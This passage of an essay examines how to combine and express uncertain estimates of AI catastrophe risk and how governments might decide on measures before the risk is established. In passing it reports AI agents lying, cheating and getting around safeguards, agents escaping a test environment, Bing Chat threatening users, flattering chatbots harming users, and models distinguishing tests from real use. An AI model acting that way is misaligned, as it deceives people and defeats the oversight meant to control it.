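*Dempster's rule* discards the impossible case and divides the other three by their total, 0.40. This gives a Belief of 50% that Mustard did it and a Plausibility of 62.5%. Ron Yager's alternative moves the 0.60 into ignorance, which gives a Belief of 20% and a Plausibility of 85%. Under both rules, the evidence against Mustard is somewhat stronger than the evidence against Plum, but Yager's rule implies that the jury knows much less.

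The result of combining AI experts' estimates depends heavily on what the experts mean by their numbers. In another of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If their remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 32%, because two partly reliable sources agree. If the remainders represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the rule gives 4.2%, because both experts think catastrophe is unlikely and each reinforces the other. When we treat the sceptics' final 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% in this second way, the combined figure is 0.03%, which is lower than either group's estimate.

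Dempster's rule also requires independent sources. Suppose 20 experts each have 5% certainty of catastrophe and are otherwise ignorant. The rule gives a combined Belief of 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. That would be reasonable if each had found a separate piece of evidence, but not if all 20 had read the same essay. For experts who are interpreting the same evidence, Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*, which gives a result close to an average. For example, pooling combines two experts' Beliefs of 4.5% and 6% into 5.2%, while Dempster's rule gives 7.8%. Most of the evidence about AI is public and widely shared, so pooling seems the safer choice for a panel.

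### Zadeh's objection

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, retell his example of two doctors with one patient. One doctor is 99% sure of meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001. The result is 100% certainty of a brain tumour, which both doctors considered very unlikely. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that the result is still 100% however small the two 1% figures become.

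The same thing could happen on a divided panel of AI experts. Suppose one is 99% sure that AI will cause extinction, another is 99% sure that people will stay in control, and each gives 1% to a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Dempster's rule would make that third future certain. If the panel considers only catastrophe and no catastrophe, and two experts are 99% sure of opposite answers, the rule gives [0.5, 0.5, 0], the same as for a fair coin, with no ignorance. Yager's rule gives [0.01, 0.01, 0.98], which represents the ignorance better but gives a policymaker almost no information.

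Dempster's rule is defensible here because each doctor had completely ruled out the other's diagnosis. If both were infallible, a tumour would be the only possibility left. The mistake is to treat fallible doctors as infallible. Sentz and Ferson describe a standard fix, which is to reduce each source's certainty before combining their opinions. If each doctor has a 10% chance of being unreliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 47% each and a tumour 1%.

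The repair works well when people know how reliable the sources are. AI experts have no record of forecasting catastrophes, so someone has to guess how reliable they are. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, are stricter and allow sources to be combined only if they could all come from a single account without conflicts. Two experts who are 99% sure of opposite outcomes would fail that test. Less extreme disagreements are harder to judge, and *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* points out that an analyst has no theory for deciding beforehand whether to trust the combined result.

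### Ranges of probabilities

An older way to admit ignorance is to give a range, such as 1% to 20%. When it expresses one person's opinion, a range contains the same information as Lohn's three numbers. The bottom of the range is the Belief and the top is the Plausibility, so 1% to 20% corresponds to [0.01, 0.80, 0.19]. The two approaches differ when people combine sources. Lohn warns that after combining conflicting evidence, Belief and Plausibility may no longer be limits on the probability.

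New evidence changes a range by changing every probability in it. If the evidence is twice as likely in a world where AI is dangerous as in one where it isn't, a range of 1% to 20% becomes 2% to 33%. The range moves up but also widens, from 19 percentage points to 31. Someone who starts with a range of 0% to 100% can't learn anything this way, because any such update leaves that range unchanged.

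A range can also leave a decision unresolved. A precaution that costs 5 units and would certainly prevent a loss of 100 is worth buying if the risk is above 5%. It is therefore worth buying if the range is 10% to 20%, but a range of 1% to 20% includes probabilities on both sides of that threshold. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives the general rule that one option is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the range.

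Ranges are also harder to score. A forecaster gains nothing by reporting the width honestly if the judge scores only the midpoint, and everyone will answer 0% to 100% if the judge rewards width. Earlier researchers had proved that no fixed scoring rule for ranges always makes honesty the best strategy. Singh and colleagues got around this by involving the person who will use the forecast. The user tells the forecaster the chances of turning the range into a decision in various ways, such as averaging or assuming the worst. One of these ways is then picked at random for the scoring. Since the forecaster doesn't know which it will be, the best strategy is to report the true range. The drawback is that the user has to decide in advance how to treat the forecaster's ignorance.

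### Whether there is a right number to find

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that catastrophes without precedent often have no single correct probability that more evidence would reveal, though giving a range might suggest that they do. It calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The probability of an asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers' repeated measurements of orbits make everyone's estimates converge.

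The essay contrasts two ways of thinking about AI. Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for patients who will otherwise die. Yudkowsky mocked this with a parable in which people welcome an approaching asteroid because it might make them immortal. The essay treats such ways of thinking like programming languages, each of which makes some theories short to write down and others long. A standard rule in the theory of inference gives shorter theories a higher starting probability, which halves with each extra bit of length.

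The choice of language can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose the risk is 90% under one theory and 1% under another. If the first theory is five bits shorter in someone's language, it starts with 32 times the weight of the second, and the overall risk is 87%. If the second is five bits shorter, the overall risk is 3.7%. Evidence should eventually correct the starting weights, but only if the theories predict different things. If both make the same predictions about the next ten years of AI, ten uneventful years won't change either estimate.

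People may even draw opposite conclusions from the same event. In the essay's example, a new AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws. Someone who fears misaligned AI concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control it and raises their estimate of the risk, while someone else expects the warning to prompt regulators to act and lowers theirs.

The argument is strongest against theories in which nothing unusual happens until the end, such as one where AI systems behave well until they can take over. Many theories of AI risk make earlier predictions. If one theory gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years and another gives almost none, ten safe years are twice as likely under the second. A forecaster who began equally confident in each should give the first a one-in-three chance after those ten years. Arguments about AI risk also rely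 on claims about training, economics and politics, many of which researchers can test. The essay therefore goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would not change anyone's starting assumptions, although it is right that the evidence so far has done little to bring the estimates together.

Its second argument is that if a catastrophe means a permanent loss of humanity's potential, no observation could confirm one, because humanity might always recover later. Any test that gives an answer by a fixed date will misclassify some futures, and people with different concepts of catastrophe will misclassify different ones. Greaves discusses several competing definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, including a loss of potential and a loss of expected value. Misclassification is a much smaller problem for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within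 a few years, since people could count the dead.

The essay doesn't conclude that all numbers are equally good, because the difficulty of translating one framework into another limits how far apart the two can be. It recommends that rival camps agree on warning signs that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on which way each sign should move their estimates. One suggested sign is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is even more cautious. It scores possible routes to disaster but doesn't convert the scores into a probability, because that would require an explicit model and supporting evidence.

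### The case for a single number

Forecasters who give single numbers can be scored and compared. A person who says 0.1% clearly disagrees with one who says 20%. If the first instead says "0.01% to 10%" and the second says "1% to 40%", the ranges overlap, and readers can't tell whether the two disagree or are both just cautious. Touzet and colleagues say the natural framework for AI risk is methods that update a probability with each new piece of evidence, because developers keep testing models and finding new behaviour.

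There is also a mathematical argument. Under a wide class of scoring rules, including the Brier score, a set of forecasts that breaks the laws of probability scores worse than some set that obeys them, whatever happens (Pruss, 2021, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*). Suppose that the player with the half-seen die uses Beliefs as forecasts, giving 1/6 to a star and 2/6 to a blank, which add up to only 1/2. The Brier scores for the two forecasts total 0.81 if a star comes up and 0.47 if it doesn't. Forecasts of 5/12 and 7/12, which come from splitting the ignorance equally, would have scored 0.68 and 0.35, which is better in both cases.

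Lohn could reply that Belief is meant to describe the evidence, not to forecast, and that the theorem applies only to someone who uses Belief to predict or bet. But a policymaker given a Belief of 0.1% may well treat it as a forecast.

The other common defence is that choices reveal a probability anyway. A government that refuses to pay 5 units to prevent a loss of 100 is acting as if the risk were below 5%, so it might as well state the figure and let people criticise it. This is a good reason to say whether the risk is above or below 5%, but one choice doesn't reveal more than that. Some patterns of choice fit a range better than a single number. Someone whose range is 1% to 20% might pay no more than 1 unit for a ticket that pays 100 if an event happens, but refuse to sell it for less than 20. At prices in between, they would neither buy nor sell. A government deciding on a precaution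 can't abstain in this way, because doing nothing is also a choice.

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Kutej and Rass warn that precise probabilities can create a misleading impression of objectivity when little is known. The Cosmos Institute cites an investment strategist who told CNBC there was a 50/50 chance that AI would destroy humanity by mid-century. Viewers are likely to mistake this subjective probability for a measurement of the danger.

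Forecasters can recover some of this information while still using probabilities, by saying how much they expect to change their minds. Of the two experts who both said 25%, the first would expect to stay at 25% whatever the results of a planned research programme. The second might see a 25% chance that the results would raise the estimate to 85% and a 75% chance that they would lower it to 5%, which still averages 25%. Once the results are in, other people can check how far the estimate moved.

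## Deciding before the risk is established

Governments deciding on AI laws this year have no agreed estimate of the risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the *evidence dilemma* in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI changes quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the danger. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

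AI companies faced a small version of this dilemma in 2025. Several tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They added safeguards before release, though they hadn't shown that the models would help. If the worry was unfounded, the main harm was probably that the models refused some questions from honest biologists. Cancelling the models would have been a much greater loss, and the companies would presumably have wanted stronger evidence before doing that.

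More testing won't necessarily resolve the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests apart from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

### The duty to justify a restriction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor base their objection on political legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government has to explain its forecasts, unlike a racing tipster, because people can't ignore a law the way they can ignore a tip. The burden of a law can also fall mostly on a few people, as it would if a government restricted the release of AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that those who want restrictions must provide the evidence for them.

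But leaving AI companies alone also exposes people to a risk, and those people could ask for a justification too. A lack of proof doesn't show that the risk is small, so inaction rests on a guess as well. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. This is a forecast of how a policy would affect an unprecedented event, and it has no past frequency or accepted model to support it either. Their principle is still a good reason for a government to explain its restrictions before imposing them, but it doesn't show that leaving companies alone is safer.

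*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence can prevent that evidence from being produced. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A dangerous technology can also have a good safety record until an accident happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart shortly after launch in 1986.

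Casper and colleagues add that industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped it play down the dangers of smoking, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a reason to ask who benefits from a demand for proof, but it can't show that the demand is wrong for AI. Casper and colleagues' other examples are acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and the warnings turned out to be right in all of them. Researchers could also study people who already smoked, but there has been no AI catastrophe to study.

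### Whether agreement can come in time

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) writes that she is very worried about AI but has more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor than most people who share her worry. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about a defendant even when they are informative. Scientists' strict standards make them slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause in 1896, about eighty years before a scientific consensus emerged. But the standards also allow people who started with very different opinions to accept the results. Cotra suspects that if governments relaxed them, vaccine bans and other destructive policies would be more likely to follow than careful regulation of AI.

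She also thinks the same strict standards have a serious chance of getting people killed, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Her example is METR's trial with early 2025 tools, which found that AI slowed programmers down. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, some participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their normal tasks without AI. The design no longer worked, and the earlier result applied to tools that programmers had stopped using.

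Cotra still hopes for a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and all of that has now happened. Researchers have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. She suggests that because AI improves so quickly, evidence and agreement may arrive faster than they did for tobacco or climate change.

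In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) expects several fundamental debates about AI to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. Irving, a former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute who also worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He uses the figure to express this uncertainty, not as a precise estimate. He concludes that people must act despite the uncertainty and should pause AI development now.

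Cotra and Irving may partly be talking about different kinds of agreement. Nobody can safely test how AI systems would behave once they could take control, so whether they would take it may well stay unresolved, as Irving expects. Technical standards don't require an answer to that question. Legislators who disagree about extinction could still require AI companies to contain their agents, because agents have already escaped.

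If the evidence will come too late, people have to act without it, but that alone isn't a reason to choose a pause over less drastic measures. Irving's case for a pause also depends on the risk being high, and his only support for that is his own estimate of 50%.

### The risk at which a measure pays for itself

How high the risk must be depends on the measure. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that a measure costing C would remove a share s of the expected loss. The measure is worth taking if it prevents more than it costs:

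p × s × L > C

p > C / (s × L)

If the loss is 1,000 units and each measure removes a tenth of it, s × L is 100. In the 2023 study of disagreement about AI risk, the sceptics' final median estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The table shows which measures each group should support.

| Cost of the measure | Risk at which it breaks even | Worth taking at 0.12%? | Worth taking at 20%? |
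|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1% | No | Yes |
| 30 | 30% | No | No |

At 0.12%, the measure prevents an expected loss of 0.12 units, so a sceptic should pay up to 0.12 units for it, while a member of the concerned group should pay up to 20. The two groups will disagree about measures that cost between 0.12 and 20 units, but both should accept any that cost less and reject any that cost more. A legislator can therefore sometimes decide without knowing which group is right.

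### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats s, the share of the loss that the measure removes, as known, but s is another forecast and could be negative. For example, a strict national law might move AI development to a country with weaker rules. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the measure costing 1 unit removes a tenth of the expected loss and a 30% chance that it adds a tenth. On average it removes 4% of the expected loss, which raises the break-even risk from 1% to 2.5%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is zero and the measure isn't worth taking at any level of risk.

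The downside of acting early is uncertain too, especially for a pause, because it includes losing whatever AI would have provided. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. It also argues that a pause could easily become permanent, since investment drives much of AI's progress and would be hard to restart after investors lost confidence. These claims are also forecasts, about the benefits of a technology that doesn't exist and about how markets would behave.

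Suppose a pause would halve the risk of a catastrophe but forgo benefits worth 100 units. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, the pause breaks even at a risk of 100 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 20%. That is the concerned group's median estimate, while Irving's 50% would clearly justify the pause. If the lost benefits were worth 300 units, the break-even risk would be 60%, and Irving's estimate would be too low to justify the pause.

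A large enough loss can also justify a measure even when the risk is tiny. Some people count all the lives that extinction would prevent, including those of distant future generations. If that raises L from 1,000 to a million, the measure costing 1 unit breaks even at 0.001%, and the sceptics should support it too. If L is infinite, any chance of extinction, however small, justifies any finite cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile because the reward is infinite. They add that even if the loss is finite, a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify drastic policies, so they want to see a method behind the 1%.

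The calculation also ignores the option of waiting for better evidence. Suppose a measure costs 5 units and would cut the loss of 1,000 units by a tenth, and a government thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. If it acts now, it prevents an expected loss of 10 units, for a net gain of 5. If it waits for research to show which figure is right, it will pay for the measure only if the risk is 20%. It then gains 15 units in half of the cases, or 7.5 on average, so waiting looks better.

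But if the answer arrives too late for the measure to work, the government gains nothing by waiting. Waiting is better only if the chance of an answer in time is above 5 / 7.5, or two-thirds. Someone as hopeful as Cotra might choose to wait before taking some measures, but Irving would not.

Finally, the formula adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A rule could pass the test easily and still ruin a small company that never built anything dangerous. So the formula can't replace the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor say a government owes the people it restricts.

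### Measures that help in many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In the formula, such a policy has other benefits, worth B, that don't depend on a catastrophe:

p > (C − B) / (s × L)

If B is at least as large as C, the break-even risk is zero or less. For example, suppose a government spends 1 unit protecting hospital computers, and this prevents 1.2 units of damage by ordinary criminals. The spending is worthwhile even if AI never causes a catastrophe, and any protection against AI-assisted attacks is an additional benefit.

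Narayanan and Kapoor's general approach in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is resilience, which means being able to adapt to unforeseen harm instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". They think AI's abilities are easier to predict than its effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, described what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his description of the technology eerily accurate, but he was mostly wrong even about the direction of its social effects. Many people also expected AI to be a major means of manipulating elections, which hasn't happened. Most observers were surprised when chatbots that flattered their users harmed some of them. Bengio and colleagues' examples of resilience include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can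 respond to new threats.

Resilience works for harms that leave people able to recover and change their methods, but it offers much less against extinction or a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to step in. But the agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, so some dangers can arise before a company releases its system.

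A government that adopted only measures with B above C would also be acting as if the risk were zero. It would reject every measure whose only benefit is to prevent a catastrophe, including those for which the concerned group would pay up to 20 units.

Casper and colleagues propose *process regulation* as a cheap way to produce evidence. It governs how developers go about their work with AI, whereas *substantive regulation* limits what they may do with it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a rule that packets must list nutrients is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules quickly.

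Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, let outsiders assess the risks, document how they would shut a system down and report serious incidents. They explain that without such requirements, companies have a reason to keep quiet about dangers, since a lawyer could later use an engineer's written warning against them in court. In February 2025 they found that the United States had fully put in place only one of the 15 measures, a national AI institute.

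These rules can still be expensive. Casper and colleagues admit that the information might lead to stricter laws or lawsuits, but reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people. Supporters of evidence-based policy can hardly object to that. Their claim that the costs are negligible is easier to accept for registration than for a full outside assessment, which may take months of skilled work.

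### Commitments with a trigger

Another way to avoid choosing between acting now and waiting is to decide in advance what evidence would justify action. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer names a dangerous ability and the safeguards it will adopt if a model turns out to have it. For instance, a company might promise to release a model only to approved users if tests show that the model can plan an attack on a power grid. Nobody has to predict when a model will gain that ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models.

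*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses a similar idea to decide which risks to work on. It rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe, but also warns that measures based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. It therefore postpones work on some risks until there is more evidence about the abilities involved, which may show that the worry was unfounded. This works only if people foresee those risks before any harm occurs, and the paper predicts that they will as long as safety research speeds up too.

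A trigger based on an observed ability can go off too late. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a safeguard, and a dangerous ability usually appears 6 months after its first warning sign. If the company starts building when it sees the sign, the safeguard will usually be ready 6 months after the ability appears. To finish on time, the company would have to start 6 months before the sign, based on a forecast.

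In November 2026, Anthropic acted on a forecast of this kind. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI's abilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position changed in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares. In one version, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than what it had observed from current models.

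A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it credited AI with only part of the increase, so the estimate doesn't settle the question.

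By relying on expectations, Anthropic could recognise the threshold before a model had clearly crossed it. But the same approach would let another company keep forecasting that its threshold was still far away, and outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test result. A company could reduce this problem by publishing a date and a measurement that would show whether its forecast was right.

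*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes further weaknesses of voluntary commitments. Developers' thresholds differ widely, and nobody can reliably confirm that a developer has crossed one. A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its rivals. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy makes any slowdown depend on whether rivals take verifiable measures.

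### Planning around the response

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments plan around what they would need to be able to do in a crisis, instead of ranking threats by likelihood. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The forecast of a pandemic was right, but the government had planned for influenza, and its plans were of little use against COVID-19. They didn't allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, which is how COVID-19 often spread.

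Officials can start planning how to respond to an AI emergency without knowing how likely it is. If an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, they can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, whom it should consult, and whether it could legally order the computers' owner to shut them down. If nobody has that power today, the gap exists whether the chance of such an escape is 0.1% or 20%.

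The method has three steps:

1. Planners collect varied scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each group they use three yes-or-no distinctions, such as whether anyone intended the outcome, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations.
2. They take each thing a government might need to do and judge it against each scenario. They ask whether it would help, whether a competent government could do it in time without preparation, whether anything could replace it, and how much harm it might do to others.
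3. They choose a rule for setting priorities. A *no-regret* rule favours abilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, while a worst-case rule counts only those that are indispensable in the most severe ones.

In a trial, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 abilities on their list. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most ranking rules, so a government might be able to start on these two before deciding how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities that could change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%. The researchers did the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings for each judgement, and they consider the results tentative.

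Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities at once. If a government had a 90% chance of managing each of the 12 independently, its chance of managing them all would be about 28%. New reporting duties for AI incidents apply in the European Union and California, and New York's begin in January 2027, but a report is useful only if the officials who receive it can act on it.

The method still requires some judgement of probability. A government can't afford to prepare everything on a list of 65 items, and if it weights every scenario equally, its choice of scenarios acts as an estimate of likelihood. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning involved terrorism, so the plans focused heavily on terrorism. A government also still needs a trigger or a forecast to decide when to pay for the more expensive preparations.

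Mengesha and colleagues would start with inexpensive preparations. A government can name the institution that would lead in each kind of crisis, and check in advance that its officials know whom to call at AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID pandemic, governments built such networks only after the crisis had begun. If these steps cost as little as the 0.05 units in the break-even table and removed a twentieth of the expected loss, they would break even at a risk of 0.1%, just below the sceptics' median.
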